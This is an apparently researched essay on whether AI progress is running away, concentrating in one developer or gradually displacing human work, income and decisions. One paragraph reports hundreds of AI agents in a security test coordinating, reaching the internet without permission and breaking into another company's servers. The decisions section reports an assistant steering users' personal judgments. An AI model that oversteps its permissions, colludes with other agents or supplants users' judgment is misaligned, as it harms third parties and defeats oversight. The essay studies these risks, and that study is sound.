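Machines can take people's jobs without coming close to matching them. A night porter at a small hotel checks in late guests, carries bags, watches the door, answers questions, and would notice the smell of smoke. A check-in screen, an electronic lock, a camera, a chatbot and a smoke alarm can take over most of this work. Each is vastly simpler than the porter, and nobody would call the five together a mind. They can't carry bags or deal with a drunk guest, so the hotel still needs a person sometimes. But if ten hotels share one porter who comes when called, nine porters lose their jobs.

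The example also shows that how far the process can go depends on how often the leftover tasks come up and whether one person can do them for many employers, not on how complex the porter is. If every guest arrived with heavy bags, each hotel would have to keep its porter, and the machines would save very little.

One post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* adds up all the world's computer power and human brainpower. It predicts that computers will make up most of the total within a few decades, and that their problem-solving ability will grow with their power if people can give them methods as good as human ones. No single computer has to match a person for this to happen.

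By this measure people are still well ahead. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, eight billion brains do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second. Matching that would take about 3.6 billion B200s, far more than anybody has built, though at his low estimate it would take only 36 million. The situation in 2026 is therefore nearly the reverse of the original claim, because a single machine can already exceed one person's computing power, but all the machines together probably don't exceed humanity's.

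### What still needs a person

Some tasks currently need a human body, no matter how many machines are available. These include carrying a pregnancy, donating blood and organs, and taking part in trials of new drugs. A few of these tasks may disappear if biologists learn to grow organs or make blood cheaply.

Other tasks need a human because of what they mean to the people involved. A defendant may want to be judged by other people even if a program makes fewer mistakes. Most people place little value on an apology from a machine that a company bought to make apologies, or on a machine's presence at a funeral. Voting is another such task, because a machine that predicted every citizen's vote perfectly would still not have given them a say.

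These tasks are the strongest remaining part of the claim, but they don't depend on complexity by any of the four measures. A juror is needed because she is a person and a fellow citizen, and she would be needed just as much if someone built a machine with more parts and wider abilities. She could lose that role if other people no longer wanted to keep the law that reserves it for her.

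## Evidence on speed and concentration: is a runaway under way, and in one system?

A machine doesn't need to match a person's complexity to help design a better machine, so an intelligence explosion could in principle have started already. Some people building AI talk as if it has. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in summer 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January. According to the same article, though, people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

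These claims conflict less than they seem to, because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. A research note from METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, lists several meanings. Some people, including Musk, count any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI research that needs no people at all. Programmers at every AI company use AI, so the weakest kind of feedback certainly exists, but an intelligence explosion requires stronger feedback.

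### Two measures of speed

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the original paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks. Each model then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because long tasks offer more chances to go wrong.

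The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, easy and hard, on one scale, so it can still distinguish between models that get nearly everything right on the easier ones.

| Model | Date | METR's 50% horizon | Epoch's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | | 142.3 |
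| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 167 |

In 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold a year. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about seventeenfold a year. Later estimates, including one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, are closer to four months, or eightfold a year.

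The increase in speed doesn't have to come from AI improving itself. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. (In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes.) A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% gets a one-time fiftyfold increase. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

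METR says that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and few of the tasks are long enough. If there were only ten, one lucky success would raise the model's score on them by ten percentage points and could lengthen the estimated horizon by many hours. The measure therefore became hard to interpret in 2026, when it would have been most interesting to look for an explosion. The estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

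At the top of its range, a model's time horizon could also grow much faster than its intelligence. If a model learned to notice and repair its mistakes as fast as it made them, it might succeed about as often on a month's work as on a day's. Its time horizon would then rise toward infinity. A sudden rise would therefore be important, but it wouldn't prove that a runaway had begun.

Epoch's index doesn't have that problem. Epoch reported that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its figures up to September 2026 give about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace went up once and then stayed roughly level. A trend fitted to all the leading models is a better guide than comparisons between individual models, which depend heavily on the models chosen and can give a different impression. For example, the index rose at less than 12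 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and at nearly 16 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made a similar case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He argues that the rate of progress has not kept climbing and that results on a set of real research tasks at OpenAI have been flat. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, likewise reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Anthropic has better data on this than any outsider, but it is judging its own products.

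### Why steady growth settles so little

A runaway would eventually show up as accelerating growth, but its early stages might look like the growth before it, just as the three cases of the growth equation look much alike in their first year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If this number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next.

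Suppose a 10% improvement in one generation of AI leads to a further 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after, and so on. The improvements total about 20%, and the process dies out. If the 10% leads instead to 12%, and the 12% to 14.4%, the process keeps growing. The two cases differ by only 7 percentage points in the first cycle, and companies release perhaps a few major generations a year, so a self-amplifying process could begin well before anybody could see it in the index.

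AI could also improve quickly without contributing to its own development, because the inputs to that development are growing fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If these inputs stopped growing, progress would slow.

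We would therefore expect steady exponential growth both in the years before an explosion and if no explosion ever happens. Such growth also fits gradual displacement, because machines can come to produce most of the world's output while the growth rate stays constant.

### Can the feedback sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring the feedback directly. They asked whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, and called such a speed-up a self-sustaining acceleration. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, their term for growth to infinity, and it might be temporary.

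In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its links, each measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. For the model they calibrated, the loop sustains an acceleration if

returns to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

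They estimated the first factor from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments, has grown at about the same rate, so the returns are about 1. They estimated the last factor from the relation between computing and Epoch's index, which gives about 6.5 when capability is measured as the exponential of the index.

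The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Raising the index by one point takes roughly 15% better algorithms, so each point must increase research effort by at least 15% for the loop to reach the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

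The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If the 16 points account for all of that increase, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1).

Both numbers are rough, and other figures in the same paper would change them a lot. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate suggests, and effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it applies only to human work. If that work makes up a third of research effort, quadrupling it raises the total by about 59%, or only 3% per point. So their conclusion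 that the loop has not been self-sustaining so far looks fairly safe.

It is less reliable as a description of the latest models, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If research effort had doubled over just the last four points, it would have grown about 19% per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and nobody outside the company knows how much research the extra computing produced. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is close to the existing trend on Epoch's index, but much of the work on it may have been finished before the increase.

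Direct tests of AI as a researcher give mixed results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models the already optimized code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4% at that rate. The AI models made only small contributions. The estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. Already optimized code is also hard to improve, but research that still matters is usually hard in the same way.

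*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) also models this limit. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Once those are picked, a person still has to climb the ladder for the rest. A faster robot would pick the low apples sooner, but it still couldn't reach the high ones.

### What could happen after full automation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe recent progress as "rapid but largely steady". They agree that the feedback has not reached the threshold, but they think it is probably getting close, and they are more worried about the next few years than about the present. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

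They estimate that once AI systems can do all AI research, a single leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. They cite estimates that r, the returns to research in the growth equation, is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. If r stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

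This is consistent with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Better AI speeds up only the part of the research that AI does, so the part people do slows the loop until AI does all of it.

The condition that nothing else gets in the way is demanding. The evidence suggests that a software-only explosion can't happen if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Those who expect an explosion hope to learn enough from small experiments. Small experiments already answer some questions, but a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one. The historical estimates of r don't settle this, because they come from years when researchers kept getting more chips.

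Cunningham and colleagues also warn that some better algorithms may help only in larger training runs. An explosion that needed bigger data centers would not depend on software alone, and data centers are slow to build and sometimes unpopular. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Feedback can also be strong for a time and then run out, which they call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI learned to improve only some stages of training, because the other stages would become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described. It could also happen if AI became superb at work that a computer can check quickly, such as code and mathematics, but improved slowly at everything else. Progress would then be explosive in algorithms and perhaps in mathematics, but not in medicine or diplomacy.

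Major training runs can also last three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that models of an intelligence explosion have left out this delay between generations of AI. He finds that growth to infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

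For example, suppose each generation takes three months, and the improvement is twofold in the first generation, fourfold in the second and eightfold in the third. Capability would grow about a thousandfold after one year and about 69 billionfold after two. It would still be finite at every date because the generations never get shorter, unlike those in Chalmers's speed explosion. That difference would matter little to people living through the second year, but three months per generation would allow some time to inspect each new model.

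### One leader or several?

The evidence for a single system is weaker than the evidence for speed. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured. By the following spring, Anthropic's models had the longest. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch's index. The two measures aren't interchangeable, but neither shows one company steadily pulling away.

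Companies that publish their models' parameters for anyone to download are not far behind either. Edwards and Emberson, whom Chan and colleagues cite, estimated in May 2026 that these open models lagged the best closed ones by four months, or about five points at the index's present rate. Bostrom thought a front-runner would usually lead by months or a few years, so the present gaps are near the short end of his range. One project's takeoff would have to be very short to finish before the others started.

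People also take ideas with them when they change companies. Axios reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research, and that Google would supply it with money and computing power. Another new company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Several well-known companies are announcing the same plan and hiring one another's staff, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to Yudkowsky's prediction that one project would come from obscurity and overtake everyone.

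So there is no singleton in 2026, or anything near one. But such a short lead would do little to prevent one if progress became much faster. If two companies stayed four months apart, with neither holding the other back, while AI progress ran at ten times today's pace for at least four months, the leader would be ahead by 40 months of progress at today's pace. On Epoch's index, the gap would grow from about 5 points to nearly 50, which is more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

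Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. It would still have to use the lead before its rivals made the same advances or stole them. A four-month head start might be long enough in computer security, where an attack can take hours, but too short in fields where the state would first have to build factories.

Computing power could also become concentrated even if software didn't. An open model four months behind the best is useful for research only to those who can run it. If one company can run a million artificial researchers and a university can run a hundred copies of a slightly older one, the university has almost the same software but a ten-thousandth of the workforce. Counting the developers near the top of an index wouldn't show this difference.

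Public rankings also leave out models that a company keeps for itself. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate a great deal of research without outsiders noticing. A company that found its best model more valuable as a researcher than as a product might delay selling it, or never sell it, and the public rankings would show nothing unusual. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool had this business plan.

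It also isn't always clear what counts as one system. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents computer-security tests that each was supposed to complete alone. The agents set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These agents belonged to one company and for a few days behaved somewhat like one organization, though nobody had designed them to. The episode shows that a large group of agents can coordinate against its owner's instructions, but not that such a group would keep cooperating for long or stay ahead of rival groups.

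### What researchers and forecasters expect

In 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely they thought an argument for an explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, 53% of respondents gave the argument at least an even chance. Because the argument assumes that AI systems already do nearly all research and development, these answers aren't forecasts that an explosion will happen. They also predate nearly all the evidence described here.

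In a METR pilot study published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times faster by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These forecasts make a general explosion in the 2020s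 look unlikely, though an explosion confined to AI research wouldn't require AI to be good at every profession. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

People inside the companies expect much earlier dates. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. He sees evidence that most forecasters don't, but he works for a company that is trying to build such a system and whose value depends partly on people believing it can.

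The disagreement was already visible in July 2025, when CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research. According to the workshop report, some observers saw AI's growing role in the laboratories as a step toward full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. More data from the companies would help to settle this. The METR note said in July 2026 that many things could cause an acceleration to fade, but that a long and rapid one could not be ruled out.

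### Observations that would favor each side

The clearest sign of a runaway would be progress that keeps speeding up when inputs other than AI's own contribution don't. If a chip shortage held computing power level for a year and Epoch's index rose by 25 points instead of 14, AI's contribution would be hard to deny. If the index rose by only 5 points, that would suggest people had mistaken the effect of more chips for the effect of better researchers. We would learn more from either result than from several more years in which everything grows together.

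Companies could also run smaller versions of this test by giving some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, with the same number of chips, and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. A gain well above 15% per index point, repeated over several generations and on problems that people find difficult, would put the feedback above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Gains that shrink as the easy problems run out would support the apple-picking model.

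Concentration should be judged by the gap in capability rather than the gap in months. If open models stay four months behind while their distance on the index keeps doubling, the leader is pulling ahead even though the lag looks stable. A company that stops selling its best model while buying far more chips would be another warning sign. Frequent changes of leader, cheap copies within months and independent discoveries of the same methods would all be evidence against a single winner, however fast the whole field was moving.

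## Evidence on human relevance: work, income and decisions

The evidence for gradual displacement has to come from what people earn, do and decide, because displacement doesn't require AI progress to speed up or one company to pull ahead. In the United States, workers' share of income is falling, though most of the fall came too early for AI to have caused it. Total employment has kept growing. Inside AI companies, machines do a fast-rising share of the coding and research. Hardly anyone counts how many decisions people still make.

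### Restrepo's model

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what would happen to wages and growth if machines could do every kind of work. He makes two assumptions:

1. Engineers learn how to turn computing power into any work that has economic value, including physical work. Each kind of work takes a finite amount of computing.
2. The total amount of computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end.

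Machines don't necessarily take over every task they can do. Replacing a good therapist might take so much computing that it is cheaper to employ one. In the model, the amount X of any kind of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labor that goes into it, Q is the computing power that goes into it, and α is how much computing it takes to replace one worker.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests the arts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

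Suppose electrical repairs are a bottleneck and machines do everything else. As computing power grows, the machines produce more, but the number of electricians stays the same. Broken wiring holds up the whole economy, so the price of a repair rises until it is worth using computers for repairs too, however much computing that takes. Machines therefore end up doing some of every bottleneck task. From then on, an electrician's work is worth only as much as the computing power needed to replace her.

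For example, suppose an economy has 100 workers and needs both office work and repairs. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of office work and repairs. Replacing one worker takes one unit of computing in the office and four in repairs.

| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
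| 39,600 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

With no computers, half the workers do office work and half do repairs. With 400 units of computing, machines do all the office work, people do all the repairs, and workers' wages double. Beyond that amount, machines do repairs as well, and wages stop rising. The workers are never worse off than at the start, but nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the computers.

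Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AI arrived. If they fell below it, a cross-section of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more than they do outside it. Workers with particular skills can still earn less than before, because the result covers only total wages.

If all 100 workers in the example stopped working, output would fall to zero in the first row but by only 1% in the last. In the last row, the labour share is also 1%, so it matches the what-would-stop measure of human relevance. Today, workers in the United States receive roughly half of income, but far more than half of output would stop without them, so the labour share understates how much depends on people.

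In this model, growth settles at a constant rate even when machines do all the science. That rate is g × (1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 30% a year and β is 2, output grows by 45% a year. But the model is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate and that software eventually stops improving. People who expect an explosion dispute these assumptions.

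The effect on wages depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and engineers are still working out how to automate each task, wages can jump up or down, and they always drop when machines become able to do the last task that only one group of workers could do. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes a similar drop for the whole economy. They rank tasks by how much computing each requires, and once machines can do them all, the returns to labor fall abruptly to the same level as the returns to capital.

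### When people would keep a share

The most doubtful assumption is that computing can replace people in every bottleneck task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops this assumption for some physical work. (Moravec's paradox is that machines often struggle with things a small child does easily, such as picking up a toy.) The paper uses a standard formula in which cognitive and physical work each earn a fixed share of income. If physical work earns 20%, and only people can do some essential part of it, labour's share of income settles at 20% instead of zero. It could rise well above that if extra cognitive work were a poor substitute for physical work, just as more house plans can't replace a builder.

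*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that people's capacity to check machines' work is another bottleneck. If companies run more AI agents than people can check, the economy fills up with work that only looks useful. This is a plausible account of the present, but the bottleneck protects people's share only while machines can't do the checking.

Wages could also fall if people and machines compete for something scarce. Restrepo concedes that a zone without AI would need land and other resources that the machine economy would also use. He replies that the total of wages and returns on land would still rise, and that people own the land. Tenants could still be worse off, since their wages could fall and they would receive no returns on land.

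The model doesn't give dates, but we can roughly estimate how fast the labour share might fall. Suppose machines can already do all bottleneck work, and replacing a person takes as much computing as a human brain does. The labour share could be at most 50% once the world's computers matched the combined computing power of all human brains, and at most 1% once they had 99 times as much. If the supply of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would go from the first level to the second in less than four years. As in the worked example of gradual displacement, a labour share that has barely changed is weak evidence that it will hold up over the next decade.

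### Income

In September 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a preliminary 53.0% for the third quarter and also calls it the lowest on record, so the bureau had presumably revised the second-quarter figure upward. Changes of a few tenths of a point between quarters therefore mean very little.

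The long decline is much larger than these revisions. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, workers' share was 63.9% at the beginning of 2000, so it has fallen by about 11 points in 26 years.

Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower figure, using pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two figures differ because the bureau's covers only businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their labor.

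Most of the decline can't be due to AI. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, put the average since the start of 2020 at 55.5%, more than eight points below the 2000 level. For about half that period, few companies used AI. Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 3.7% of firms reported using it in September 2023. GDN Online names older causes, including weaker unions and globalization.

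The latest part of the fall is harder to explain. Scheid reasonably credits AI with some of the recent productivity growth, but higher productivity doesn't automatically reduce workers' share. The labor share is the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, that labor cost rose by 2.4%, so the share fell because businesses raised their prices even faster. They could have done this because machines saved them money that they didn't pass on to customers, or because competition weakened or energy became more expensive. There seems to be no good estimate of how much AI contributed.

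Other countries have seen smaller changes. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that the labour share of world income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004, to 52.4%. It dated well over a third of that fall to the pandemic years, and found little change after 2022, when generative AI began to spread. If AI were already the main influence on labour shares, we would expect a clearer change after 2022 in other rich countries too.

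### Employment

The best evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from data on young American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks language models could help with or take over. They then compared employment in June 2026 with that in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

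There were no widespread job losses in the sample. Total employment rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among older workers in the same occupations.

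This gap arose because companies hired fewer young people, not because they fired them, and base salaries hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where it mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. The losses were concentrated in the first group. The researchers suggest that language models replace what graduates learn from textbooks better than what experienced workers learn on the job.

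They do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own results are reasons to doubt that it did. When they compare occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 percentage points to 9. For 2022 to 2024, the difference was 13 points in the ADP records but about 2 points, and possibly zero, in a national census survey. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. The end of that boom explains about 13 points of the 30-point fall since mid-2020. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position, which the end of the boom wouldn't explain.

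### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that working from home explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. A manager who never sits near a trainee takes longer to notice the trainee's mistakes, and the trainee learns more slowly. A company with many remote staff may therefore prefer to hire somebody who already knows the job.

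AI and remote work affect nearly the same occupations, so a study that measures only one of them can easily pick up the effect of the other. Software developers rank near the top in exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyzed AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

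They also tested whether poor measurement of AI exposure could have produced this result. They simulated data in which AI was the true cause, then added increasing random error to the AI measure. The error had to be implausibly large before the analysis wrongly attributed the effect to remote work. Companies that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors, which is more direct evidence than a ranking of occupations.

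Several other researchers favor the same explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before the release of ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from AI exposure. According to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.1% to 3.7%, so AI and all other causes together account for about 0.2 percentage points.

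Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also found that young people's employment weakened in exposed occupations that are hard to do from home. Remote work can't easily explain why companies would hire fewer bank tellers and receptionists, who are among the more exposed workers in this group.

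The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a different objection, that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that the job market is weak for young people in general, but it doesn't rule out a further effect of AI, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap within occupations that employ few graduates.

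Both explanations are probably partly true. Remote work fits the beginning of the decline better, since few companies used AI in 2022. AI fits the latest figures somewhat better, because the gap kept widening through mid-2026 as models improved and more companies adopted them. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, so they miss the most recent widening. Evidence from other countries doesn't settle the question. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that youth unemployment has risen in eight of eleven world regions since 2023, but also cites the European Central Bank's view that nobody can yet attribute the pattern to AI or remote work.

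Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would explain little of the fall in the labour share. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If their employment in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment would be about 1.2% higher. If employers kept all the wages they saved, the labour share would fall by less than 0.7 percentage points, and probably much less, since young workers earn less than average.

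Whether remote work or AI is the cause matters more for the future than for the present totals. If it is remote work, companies still need people and have only become worse at training them. But if it is AI, companies may have stopped needing beginners' work, and it isn't obvious where experienced workers will come from in twenty years.

### Code and research

Machines' share of cognitive work has risen fastest inside the companies that build them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic added a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February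 to 26% in August.

These companies measure themselves, and they benefit from impressive numbers. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Outsiders can't check whether another rater would have put the figure at 10% or 40%, although the direction of change is probably right.

The share of code written by AI is also hard to interpret. Since the 1960s, programs called compilers have produced most of the instructions that computers carry out, by translating programmers' code into machine instructions. Compilers did not make programmers irrelevant, because programmers still decided what the software should do. If an engineer describes a feature in two sentences and Claude writes 500 lines, Claude has written nearly all the code, but the engineer may have made the most important choices. Anthropic's measure of leadership is therefore more relevant, though harder to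 define.

In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Downloads did not increase to match.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work behind a release. If coding originally took a little over a third of the time, a 2.8-fold speedup in coding would raise releases by 30%, provided everything else took as long as before. The rest might include choosing what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with customers. People also have only so much time for new software, which may also explain the flat downloads. These figures show that human work still holds back output, but that could change because AI companies are trying to automate review and testing too.

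Independent tests also find that AI agents' judgment lags behind their engineering. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions from two unpublished research projects. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results of both projects. A further run on one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and the judges may have preferred their own approach. Still, the judges had not built the AI, so the test provides an independent check that Anthropic's figure lacks.

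Machines are doing a growing share of cognitive work in the parts of the economy where AI is most capable. No comparable figures exist for law, medicine or teaching, or for the economy as a whole.

### Decisions

The most direct study of people handing their judgment to AI also comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's co-authors on gradual disempowerment, took part in the study.

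Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. In some, Claude told users that another person was morally wrong, or wrote complete messages to partners or relatives that the users apparently sent unchanged. At a rate of one in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such cases daily.

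Two other findings bear more directly on displacement. The potential for this kind of harm became more common over the study period, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it. People may therefore not object to handing over judgments they would have done better to make themselves. But the researchers saw only the conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what users did afterwards.

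The study also measures something narrower than the share of decisions that people make themselves. If someone asks an AI which mortgage to take, gets sound advice and follows it, the AI hasn't distorted her beliefs or values, so she wouldn't count as a severe case. But if a hundred million people did the same, AI would in effect be choosing most of the country's mortgages. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about this kind of influence, which the study wasn't designed to measure.

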